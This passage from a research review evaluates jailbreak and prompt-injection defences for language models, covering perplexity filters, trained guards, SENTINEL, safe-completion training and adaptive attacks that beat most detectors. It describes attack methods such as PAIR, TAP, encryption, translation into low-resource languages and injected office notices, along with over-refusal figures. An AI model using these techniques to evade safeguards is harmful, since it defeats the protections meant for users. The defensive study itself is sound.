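| Paraphrase-and-vote, learned choice of rewrites | 22 | 28 |
| Erase-and-Check | 6 | 12 |

Lin and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which adds typos and then rewrites the prompt, so they had no incentive to overstate how well competing defences worked. Robey and colleagues had also found that SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defences did less well against AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger program that combines several jailbreak strategies. It succeeded 80% of the time on undefended Vicuna, and between 37% and 56% against SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and the two versions of paraphrase-and-vote.

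These results are hard to reconcile with the audit's reasoning about rewrites. The researchers argue that if the attack is the meaning of the prompt, a rewrite that preserves the meaning must preserve the attack. But a jailbreak has to both ask for something harmful and stop the model from refusing. A paraphrase keeps the request, but the model may now refuse it if the jailbreak depended on a particular phrase or a detail of the story.

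Some fluent jailbreaks are probably more fragile than others. PAIR rewords a request until it works on a particular model, so the final wording may only just succeed. A jailbreak that spreads on Reddit has usually worked for many people, often on more than one model, so it may survive a few typos or a paraphrase. This would explain why SmoothLLM did well against PAIR and badly against prompts from the wild, but nobody has tested it directly. How the defence chooses its rewrites also matters. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was about half as high when the defence learned which rewrites to use as when it picked them at random. The audit mentions using seven rewritten copies but doesn't describe how they were chosen.

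Erase-and-Check's low figure against PAIR has a simpler explanation. Its classifier judges prompts by meaning and checks the full prompt first, so it can flag a fluent attack before the defence deletes anything. The defence's success against such attacks depends on how well the classifier recognises their harmful meaning, and a different classifier could produce results as poor as those in the audit.

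Erase-and-Check also seems to have blocked many harmless prompts. When Lin and colleagues added it to Vicuna, the model's accuracy on a standard instruction-following test fell from 38.1% to 19.3%. Since the defence never alters a prompt that it accepts, it must have blocked about half of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have followed correctly. Kumar and colleagues had reported that it accepted 97% of safe prompts, but ChatGPT had written those prompts for their experiment. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy to 19.8%, because the model had to answer instructions full of typos. Accuracy was 35.4% with paraphrase-and-vote using the learned choice of rewrites, and 37.7% with the perplexity filter, which did almost nothing against PAIR.

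## How the filters treat innocent text, other languages and dialects

Perplexity filters reject far fewer harmless prompts than Erase-and-Check seems to have done, at least in English. The rate depends on where the designer sets the limit, which model computes the score, and which language or dialect the user writes in.

### Ordinary instructions in English

Jain and colleagues ran their filters on normal instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test prompts for chatbots. On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly rejected 6.29% of them and the windowed filter 8.87%. The rates differed widely between the five models that did the scoring. The whole-prompt filter rejected under 3% of the instructions with Falcon and 11% with Vicuna, while the windowed filter rejected 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

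Their limit, the highest score in AdvBench, probably explains much of this. People ask chatbots for a much wider range of things than AdvBench contains, so some ordinary instructions will score above that limit. The limit that Boreiko and colleagues based on ordinary text let through 99.9% of a separate collection of varied instructions. *LatentBreak* (2025), a study of a fluent attack, also chose a false-positive rate first, 0.5%, and set the limit to match.

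A low false-alarm rate on short instructions may not carry over to long documents, because a windowed filter has more chances to reject a longer text. Suppose one in 1,000 innocent eight-token windows exceeds the limit. If the windows were independent, a 20-token question, which contains 13 windows, would fail about 1.3% of the time, and a 1,000-token report, which contains 993, would fail about 63% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the true figure for the report would be lower, but a designer who expects users to paste in emails and web pages should measure false alarms on those too.

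### How many flags are right

Small differences in this rate matter a lot. Take again an invented service that receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, but suppose now that only 100 of the harmful ones contain odd strings. The filter catches all 100. The other 900 are fluent, and it misses every one, much as the perplexity detector in *Breaking the Assumptions* did. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the 999,000 innocent prompts, the share of flags that are right is

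$$\frac{100}{100+999{,}000\,f}$$

| False-positive rate | Innocent prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.29% | about 62,800 | about 1 in 630 |
| 1% | 9,990 | about 1 in 101 |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | about 1 in 51 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 1 in 11 |

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) argues that deployed safety systems need strict limits on false positives, and focuses on rates of 1% or less. The filter in this example could flag no more than one innocent prompt in 10,000 for half its flags to be right.

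The share of correct flags affects what a company can reasonably do with them. At 6.29%, refusing every flagged prompt would turn away nearly 63,000 innocent ones to stop 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to a slower check, which would be more sensible because it takes only computing time. They also suggest using flags to help identify malicious users, but this would need much more evidence than a single flag, since almost everyone flagged would be innocent.

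### Languages other than English

Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 plainly worded harmful requests into 12 languages and ran their filter on them. The filter ignores what a request is about, so it would probably reject innocent requests at similar rates.

| Language | Requests rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7 |
| Hungarian | 60.3 |
| Polish | 52.3 |
| Czech | 51.7 |
| French | 37.7 |
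| German | 29.0 |
| Spanish | 26.3 |
| Turkish | 17.3 |
| Russian | 1.0 |
| English (original) | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 0.3 |
| Korean | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 0.0 |

Boreiko and colleagues say that the filter generalises well to different languages on average. This seems generous, because the filter rejects more than a third of requests in French, and few companies could offer a service with that rejection rate.

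One cause is that the table of token pairs was built from text that is officially English only, so a pair that is common in Finnish may never occur in the source text. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in 500 and an unseen pair gets one in 10 million. An eight-token window contains seven pairs. If three are unseen, the window's perplexity is about 35,000, just under the limit of 38,276. If four are unseen, it is about 143,000. The filter can therefore let through one strange surname in an English sentence, but not a whole phrase in a language that is rare in the source text.

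Word structure is another cause. Finnish adds endings where English uses separate words, so "taloissamme" means "in our houses". A Finnish noun has many such forms, and each is rarer than the English words it replaces.

The filter's rejection rates follow the alphabet more closely than word structure, which is how Boreiko and colleagues group the languages. The filter rejected at least 17% of requests in every foreign language that uses the Latin alphabet, and at most 1% in every language that doesn't. It rejected only 1% of the Russian requests, although they class Russian with Finnish as a language with complex words.

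The likely reason is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2's tokeniser and warn that tokenisers designed around English can badly distort scores in other languages. Such a tokeniser has few whole-word tokens for Korean or Chinese, so it cuts the text into single characters or parts of characters. These pieces come from a smaller set, and after the first part of a character the next part is often easy to guess. Perplexity is an average per token, so many predictable pieces lower it.

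For the same reason, a rejection rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a filter handles a language well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that the language a moderation system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if you count only false positives. If a filter gives almost any run of Chinese characters a low score, it may also accept Chinese gibberish, which a test on well-formed requests can't reveal.

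A different scoring model would change these results. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) translated English texts and scored both versions with recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In one collection, the French version typically had 0.64 times the perplexity of the English. The ratio was 0.71 for Polish, 0.42 for Hindi, 0.24 for Khmer, 1.26 for Chinese and 1.38 for Yoruba. A filter that used such a model with a limit set for English would probably accept most French and Polish text, and might be too lenient with Khmer. English text in alternating capitals, though unnatural, had only 0.73 times the perplexity of the normal version.

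A filter's overall false-positive rate can hide these differences. Suppose 5% of the innocent prompts in the earlier example are in French, and the filter rejects 37.7% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall rate is about 2%, which might look tolerable even though about 95% of the false positives affect people writing in French and only about one flag in 200 is correct.

### Code, tables and names

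A lot of useful text is hard to predict, so it gets a high score. Users often need to give a chatbot details that it could not have predicted, such as an order number, a customer's surname, the figures in a sales table or the names that a programmer invents for variables.

Perplexity also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. A random six-digit order number has a million equally likely values. If the tokeniser gives each digit its own token, the number has a perplexity of 10. If it uses two three-digit tokens, the perplexity is 1,000, which is about Alon and Kamfonas's cut-off. The number is equally unpredictable in both cases, but a column of such numbers might pass a filter that uses the first tokeniser and fail one that uses the second.

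A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also more text of this kind. Boreiko and colleagues traced the pairs in successful attacks back to their sources and found that some were rare and typical of Reddit threads or computer code. On Llama 2, GCG strings that passed the filter used far more pairs from Reddit than ordinary text does. A limit low enough to exclude those pairs would also affect people who write like Reddit users.

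### Dialects of English

Speakers of some English dialects also get higher perplexity scores for saying the same thing. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, compared perplexity on two sets of tweets. Perplexity was higher on the tweets in African American English at every model size, and the gap didn't close as the models grew.

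The tweets came from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected 830,000 tweets from users whom a statistical model rated at least 80% likely to use terms associated with African Americans, and 7.3 million from a matching group associated with white Americans. The two groups may have tweeted about different things, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter.

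A later study, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), hid phrases in matched texts with the same meaning and measured how well models predicted the missing words. Perplexity was generally higher for the African American Language versions, and the largest differences were in verb phrases.

Yang measured the gap with several collections of text. In one, people had rewritten African American English tweets in standard American English. The original tweet typically had 2.9 times the perplexity of its rewrite and was harder for models to predict in 92% of pairs. In a second, a program had converted standard English into five dialects. This multiplied perplexity by 1.5 for Chicano English, 2.1 for Appalachian, 3.1 for African American, 4.0 for Indian and 4.9 for Singaporean English. Replacing one character in 20 at random raised perplexity about as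 much as the conversion to African American English. In a third collection, of reasoning problems, the ratio for African American English was only 1.65, so it depends a lot on the text.

The tokeniser can't be the whole explanation this time. Indian and Singaporean English had the highest perplexity, yet they typically needed slightly fewer tokens than standard English. Yang also had nine models process text one character at a time. In 93% of pairs, their next-character predictions were less certain for the African American version, which suggests that the models had learned the difference in training.

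Yang didn't run a filter, so these figures aren't false-positive rates, but they do show how a single limit can affect people differently. If a dialect triples perplexity, a limit of 1,000 is as strict for its speakers as a limit of about 333 would be for everyone else. Most short, simple messages would pass either way, but one with a few names or technical terms might pass in standard English and fail in dialect.

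### Non-native writers

One well-known study found the reverse problem for people who write English as a second language, whose essays were flagged for being too predictable. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven programs that try to tell whether a computer wrote a text. These programs treat low perplexity as a warning sign, because language models tend to write predictably. On average, they wrongly attributed 61% of 91 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers to AI. The 18 essays that all seven flagged had even lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT gave the essays a richer vocabulary, their perplexity rose and the error rate fell to 12%.

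A filter that rejects high perplexity would be less likely to stop such essays, so this study isn't evidence that it blocks non-native writers. But exam essays are written carefully, and a hurried message with spelling mistakes might still have high perplexity. In Yang's tests, deleting one character in 20 raised perplexity by a factor of 1.4 to 3.5.

A different kind of check could flag unusually *low* perplexity to catch strings that an attacker has hidden in ordinary text. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that this would flag non-native writers' text more often than native writers'.

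### Guards that judge meaning

A meaning-based guard should in principle treat a question the same way in any dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Not Safe for All* on filters that check requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 innocent and 2,216 harmful prompts in five dialects. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the innocent prompts in standard English and 43.8% of their Chicano English versions.

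The worst-affected dialects did not have the highest perplexity. The next table shows these results alongside Yang's, although the two studies used different texts.

| Dialect | Perplexity relative to standard English (Yang) | Innocent prompts that NSFW-T flagged (Kim, Choi and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 1 | 15.6% |
| Chicano | 1.5 | 43.8% |
| African American | 3.1 | 32.4% |
| Indian | 4.0 | 15.7% |
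| Singaporean | 4.9 | 21.3% |

NSFW-T seems to have learned to associate certain dialects with harmful content. If it were only reacting to unfamiliar text, Indian English should have done worse than Chicano English, but it didn't. Kim, Choi and Kim also tested this directly by adding typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The errors hardly changed how many innocent prompts NSFW-T flagged.

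OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, flagged almost no innocent prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts, so real speakers' messages might produce different results.

Differences between languages can be larger. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote safe and unsafe prompts about the same local situations in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less, where random guessing would score about 50% on a set divided evenly between safe and unsafe prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag safe ones. The strongest general-purpose models did much better, so the task wasn't impossible.

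A guard can also fail in a language it handles well elsewhere. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guards on prompts from Taiwan, where people mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien and use a lot of local slang. Llama Guard 3 missed 43.6% of the unsafe prompts. About 69% of these were phrased as gossipy questions, a common format on Taiwanese forums that can make an insult look like curiosity. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard missed fewer unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 21 safe ones, 18 of them about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine.

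Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed harm both occur because systems judge a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages, using hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

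Their tests concern hate speech, and nobody has yet shown that a system trained to recognise what messages do would treat languages more equally. One of their examples raises the same difficulty as the question about locks. A stranger and an older brother might both tell a child not to tell Mum about their chats, but the brother is planning a surprise present.

### Harmful requests in less common languages

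If safety training works badly in some languages, an attacker can ask in one of them. In the best-known example, from 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues recount that translation raised the share of requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The translated requests were ordinary sentences, so the attack was fluent and took no skill beyond using a translation program.

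Newer models behave differently. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on harmful requests in English and in African languages including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. It sorted the answers into harmful ones, refusals and "deflections", in which the model neither helped nor refused, usually because it hadn't understood the request.

| Average over 16 models | English | African languages |
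|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The consistent effect was failed comprehension. The harmful share rose for some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 13.9% to 32.6%), and fell for others, such as Grok 4 (from 23.1% to 9.0%).

These averages understate the language effect for standard requests. They combine three sets of prompts, two of which refer to African places, names and institutions, and the English versions of those two sets already drew harmful answers quite often. For example, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the standard English requests but 23% of those adapted to African settings. For direct translations of the 100 standard requests, the share of harmful answers rose in eight of the nine models with detailed results, from an average of about 6% in English to 15% in the African languages, which is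 still far below 79%.

All these figures are uncertain because the judge was another language model, GPT-4.1. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. A defence that checks a model's answers in Amharic might be similarly unreliable.

A deflection does no harm, but it isn't a safeguard, because the next model may understand the question. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflections of locally written Amharic requests fell from 50% to 27%, and harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Azime and colleagues found that broken or incomplete answers can be mistaken for refusals and make a model look safer than it is.

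A naturalness filter offers little protection against a harmful request in good Yoruba, because the request is natural text. A filter that blocked it for being in Yoruba would also block the same person's question about school fees.

### What it takes to fix each kind of filter

Judging prompts by meaning instead of naturalness therefore changes the language problem but doesn't solve it. A perplexity filter with a limit set for English mostly blocks innocent users. A meaning-based guard can do the same, and can also miss harmful prompts in languages it handles poorly. Intent-based detectors have similar trouble. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) notes that jailbreaks are often harder to distinguish from innocent prompts in languages with little training data.

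A perplexity filter is easier to fix. The designer can set a separate limit for each language using ordinary text, which nobody has to label as harmful or harmless. But the software must then recognise the language, which is difficult when people mix two in one sentence. Attackers could also use whichever language has the loosest limit.

A guard needs examples labelled by local people, but it may not need many. When Kim, Choi and Kim trained a filter only on standard English, its false-positive rates for dialect and standard English differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. The difference almost disappeared when dialect prompts made up just 1% of the training data. Azime and colleagues trained a small guard for African languages that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size.

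Chu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. The share of unsafe prompts it caught rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. When retrained on only 1,078 prompts, it caught 97.7% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. In all three studies, the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the guards may do worse with real users.

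A better limit for Finnish stops a perplexity filter from rejecting innocent Finnish prompts, but the filter will still miss fluent harmful requests in Finnish. Training a guard on good Finnish examples takes more work, but it could reduce both kinds of error.

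## Experiments with defences that judge meaning, intent or the answer

Good training examples can help a guard in any language, but they don't show how it performs against someone trying to get past it. Researchers have tested guards on many of the attacks used to test perplexity filters. They have also tested defences that look for the intent behind a prompt or judge the answer.

### How a trained guard labels a request

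In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a typical recent guard. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on 464,092 Russian and English texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Where possible, they paired a harmful text with an innocent one on a related subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. This makes it harder for the guard to succeed by reacting to the subject alone.

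To judge a prompt, the guard gives a score to each of two possible next words, "unsafe" and "safe". If the scores are *u* and *v*, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p=\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+e^{v}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73, so the guard labels the prompt unsafe. This typically takes 14 milliseconds. The guard can judge a model's answer in the same way.

Guards still make many mistakes on hard cases. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on 19 groups of tests, some of which contain innocent text that resembles harmful text. The median guard wrongly flagged 22.7% of safe texts and missed 22.2% of harmful ones.

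### Working out what a prompt asks for

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) proposes a defence that needs no separate guard. The model first receives the user's prompt with an instruction to identify the essential intention behind it. It then receives that whole exchange, including its own statement of the intention, with an instruction to write the final answer. Suppose someone asks for a scene in which a burglar teaches an apprentice to open a particular lock. If the model first writes that the user wants instructions for opening that lock, it is more likely to refuse.

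But the model has to read the jailbreak to summarise it, so the jailbreak can also distort the summary. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can defeat defences based on extra instructions by telling the model to ignore those instructions or to play a malicious character.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) introduced back-translation, which works from the answer instead. The model answers the prompt as usual, but the system holds the answer back. A model then reads only the answer and guesses what prompt could have led to it. The system gives the guessed prompt to the original model, and if the model refuses it, the user gets a refusal. The attacker didn't write the guessed prompt, so it probably contains the request without the disguise.

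This helps only if the model would refuse the undisguised request. It would do little for a model like Falcon, which answers most plain harmful requests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues built a newer defence, SENTINEL, that compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing. It cuts both into short overlapping stretches and uses the model's internal activity to measure how close they are in meaning. It then looks for weights *p* on the prompt's stretches and *q* on the answer's that minimise

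$$p^{\top}D_{xy}\,q-\alpha\left(p^{\top}D_{xx}\,p+q^{\top}D_{yy}\,q\right)$$

where $D_{xy}$ contains the distances between stretches of the prompt and stretches of the answer, while $D_{xx}$ and $D_{yy}$ contain the distances within each text. The first term is small when the heavily weighted stretches of the two texts have similar meanings. The second term, whose strength α sets, stops the method from putting all the weight on a single pair. If a prompt asks for a poem about a lock and the answer mostly explains how to open it, the words about the lock will get more weight than the words about poetry.

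SENTINEL removes the words with low weights and measures how strongly the rest produces a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal in the model. If the result exceeds a limit, SENTINEL stops the answer. The table shows, in per cent, how often PAIR, which rewrites requests in fluent language, succeeded with and without this defence. It also shows how often the models refused innocent questions chosen to resemble harmful ones.

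| Model | PAIR succeeds, no defence | PAIR succeeds, SENTINEL | Borderline questions refused, no defence | Borderline questions refused, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 29.7 |
| Mistral | 67.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna | 67.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 20.8 |

SENTINEL stopped most of the attacks that a perplexity filter lets through. The models wrongly refused only 1.6% to 3.1% of everyday questions, but someone who often has legitimate questions about medicines, weapons or crime would notice the difference.

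Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model, who tried to make SENTINEL give low weights to the important words. The attack succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. Strings that confused the weighting usually led to off-topic or nonsensical answers, and strings that kept the answer on topic also made the request easy to find.

In all three methods, "intention" means what the prompt asks for, so they can't distinguish a locksmith from a burglar who types the same words.

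### Training a model to give safer answers

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a prompt often doesn't reveal what its sender intends. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. The researchers asked o3 how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, phrasing the request as a technical calculation, and it gave a full answer with figures. It refused when they made the wording slightly more suspicious, although both prompts asked for the same information. A fireworks technician, a physics student or a bomber might want this information, and the wording is poor evidence of which one is asking.

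They instead train the model to judge its own answer. In the first stage, a model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written policy for that type of content, and reasons about the policy before it answers. It can answer fully, give only general and safe information, or refuse and suggest something else. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but leave the policy out of the prompt so that the model learns to apply it unaided.

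In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

$$r=h\times s$$

Here *h* measures how helpful the answer is and *s* how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer. But helpfulness can also make up for a minor violation. An answer with scores of 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the safe refusal, so the safety score has to fall steeply enough as answers become more dangerous to prevent this.

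OpenAI also changed its policy. It used to ask whether a prompt was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now asks whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. Stated intent still counts. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that it would normally provide.

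Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model that differed only in this training. The new version was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained in the new way. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often when the purpose was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

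Another model graded all these answers, but people broadly agreed with it. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version. They found the new version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old version's 30%.

On malicious prompts, the new version's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals.

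More importantly, the remaining failures were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Unlike a filter, which cannot limit the answer once it has missed a prompt, this training can still make the answer less useful to an attacker.

These experiments used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and did not include an attacker who adapted to the training. They are good evidence that a model can handle ambiguous questions without guessing who is asking, but weak evidence that it can resist a determined jailbreak. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on giving safe, informative answers instead of bare refusals.

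### Six filters against ten attacks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on both the prompt and the answer. The researchers collected 417 harmful requests and matched each with an innocent one on the same topic. They used ten jailbreak methods to disguise the harmful requests and sent them to seven models.

The first two columns of percentages below show how the filters handled the plain requests. The other two show how many disguised prompts they caught before GPT-4o answered. PAIR writes fluent prompts, while CodeChameleon turns a request into a programming task and encrypts it.

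| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Matched innocent requests flagged | PAIR prompts caught | CodeChameleon prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77 | 5 | 48 | 10 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 | 38 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 36 | 100 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 53 | 0 |
| o3, used as a filter | 99 | 14 | 94 | 97 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because it flagged every innocent request, and a filter that flags everything will also flag attacks. The better evidence comes from o3, which caught nearly all the disguised prompts but wrongly flagged one in seven innocent requests.

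These innocent requests were unusually hard to classify. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had changed in recent decades. Llama Guard's 6% is therefore not comparable with the similar rate that Jain and colleagues measured for a perplexity filter on ordinary instructions. Llama Guard would probably flag a smaller share of everyday prompts.

Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds to check a conversation, while o3 took 7.22 seconds. (The text of the paper gives these figures in milliseconds, but seconds are far more plausible for a model that reasons before it answers.) Each o3 check cost just under a cent, so a service with a million conversations a day would pay about $9,600 a day.

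Checking the answer as well as the prompt helped a lot against some attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 10% of CodeChameleon's prompts to GPT-4o but 59% of the answers. Llama Guard caught 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers, and only 13% of attempts passed both checks. Encryption can hide a request from a guard, but the attacker usually wants a readable answer.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, did not include an attacker who knew about the filter. The 2026 version adds a small test with TAP, a program that keeps rewriting a request until a judge confirms that the answer is harmful. Against Mistral with no filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced this to 28.4%. But a modified TAP that kept going until the answer also passed the filter succeeded 88.3% of the time.

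The change raised the average number of rounds from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues consider this a meaningful increase in the effort an attack takes, but 1.4 extra rounds is very little for an automated program.

Boreiko and colleagues saw much the same pattern with a perplexity filter, which stopped their best attack only until the attacker adapted. The studies used different models and attacks, so their figures don't show which filter is better. But the objection that attackers can adapt to perplexity filters also applies to moderation tools.

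### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. Four of the defences were detectors trained to spot prompt injections or jailbreaks.

To test the detectors, Nasr and colleagues used a simulated office in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. A language model wrote a text meant to make the agent do something harmful, and this text was planted in material the agent would read. A second model scored how close the attack had come to working, and the first model used this score and the detector's output to write better texts. Each search allowed up to 800 attempts.

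| Detector | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini (%) | Typical attempts before success, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 13 | 74 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 75 | 21 | 72 |
| Protect AI | 90 | 81 | 30 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 56 | 22 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 | 46 | 39 |

With Gemini, the search beat three of the four detectors about 90% of the time or more, and PIGuard 71% of the time. PIGuard gave the most protection on both models. But it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed, and an operator might get similar protection by giving the agent fewer tasks.

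Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices. They contained no gibberish or obvious sign of malice, and presented the harmful action as a normal step in the work. Nasr and colleagues think a detector could not flag such texts without also flagging many more innocent ones. They didn't test a perplexity filter, but one that accepts ordinary office email would probably accept most of these texts too.

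MELON, a defence that watches the agent's actions, did no better. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the planted text must have caused it. This test doesn't depend on how the text looks, but the search still succeeded 89% of the time with Gemini. With Llama 3.3, it succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time because it found texts that took effect only in the first run.

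The study also gives a reason to be cautious about SENTINEL. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared SENTINEL with Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model, and found that no attack beat Circuit Breakers more than 5.3% of the time on Llama 3. Nasr and colleagues beat Circuit Breakers every time. SENTINEL did well against its designers' adaptive attack, but several of the defences that later failed had also done well against adaptive attacks by their own designers.

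### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote planted texts by hand, watched how the agent responded and tried again. For each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the search program attempted, at least one contestant succeeded. The program succeeded on 69% of these combinations.

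The comparison is slightly unfair, because the program made one run and many people worked on each problem. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded 75% of the time, and the program did better than the other two. People were still more efficient as a group, since they usually needed fewer attempts to find the first text that worked.

The detectors often failed to lower the success rate of individual attempts. With PromptGuard in place, the rate was higher on five of six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptGuard may not have caused the increase, because the two groups of attempts may have come from people with different skills. MELON lowered the rate on most models, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. A company that could suspend an attacker after a few failures would benefit from the lower rate, even though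 somebody eventually got through.

Nasr and colleagues aimed to find out whether a strong attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They still recommend detectors as one part of a system, because they are easy to add and stop unskilled attackers. Jain and colleagues defend perplexity filters for much the same reasons.

### Text that guards can't read

The best argument for keeping a naturalness test is that a guard learns mostly from ordinary language, so it may miss a harmful request written in another form. Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, disguised ten harmful requests in four ways: encoding the text, drawing key words with keyboard characters, splitting the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, and adding an optimised string. They call these prompt injections, but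 the user sends them directly, so they are jailbreaks in the sense used here.

Across 14 chat models, the average success rates were 46% for encoding, 45% for drawings, 52% for splitting and 38% for optimised strings. These figures overstate the danger because Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, including unrelated replies from three models that could not decode the encoded requests. However, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to all ten drawings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the encoded requests and refused them.

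The experiment tested chat models, not guards, so it doesn't show that guards miss such text. The results for CodeChameleon are more relevant, and they vary by guard. GradSafe caught 53% of PAIR's fluent prompts but none of CodeChameleon's encrypted ones, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 48% and 10% respectively. Llama Guard did equally badly on both, while InjecGuard and o3 caught nearly all the encrypted prompts.

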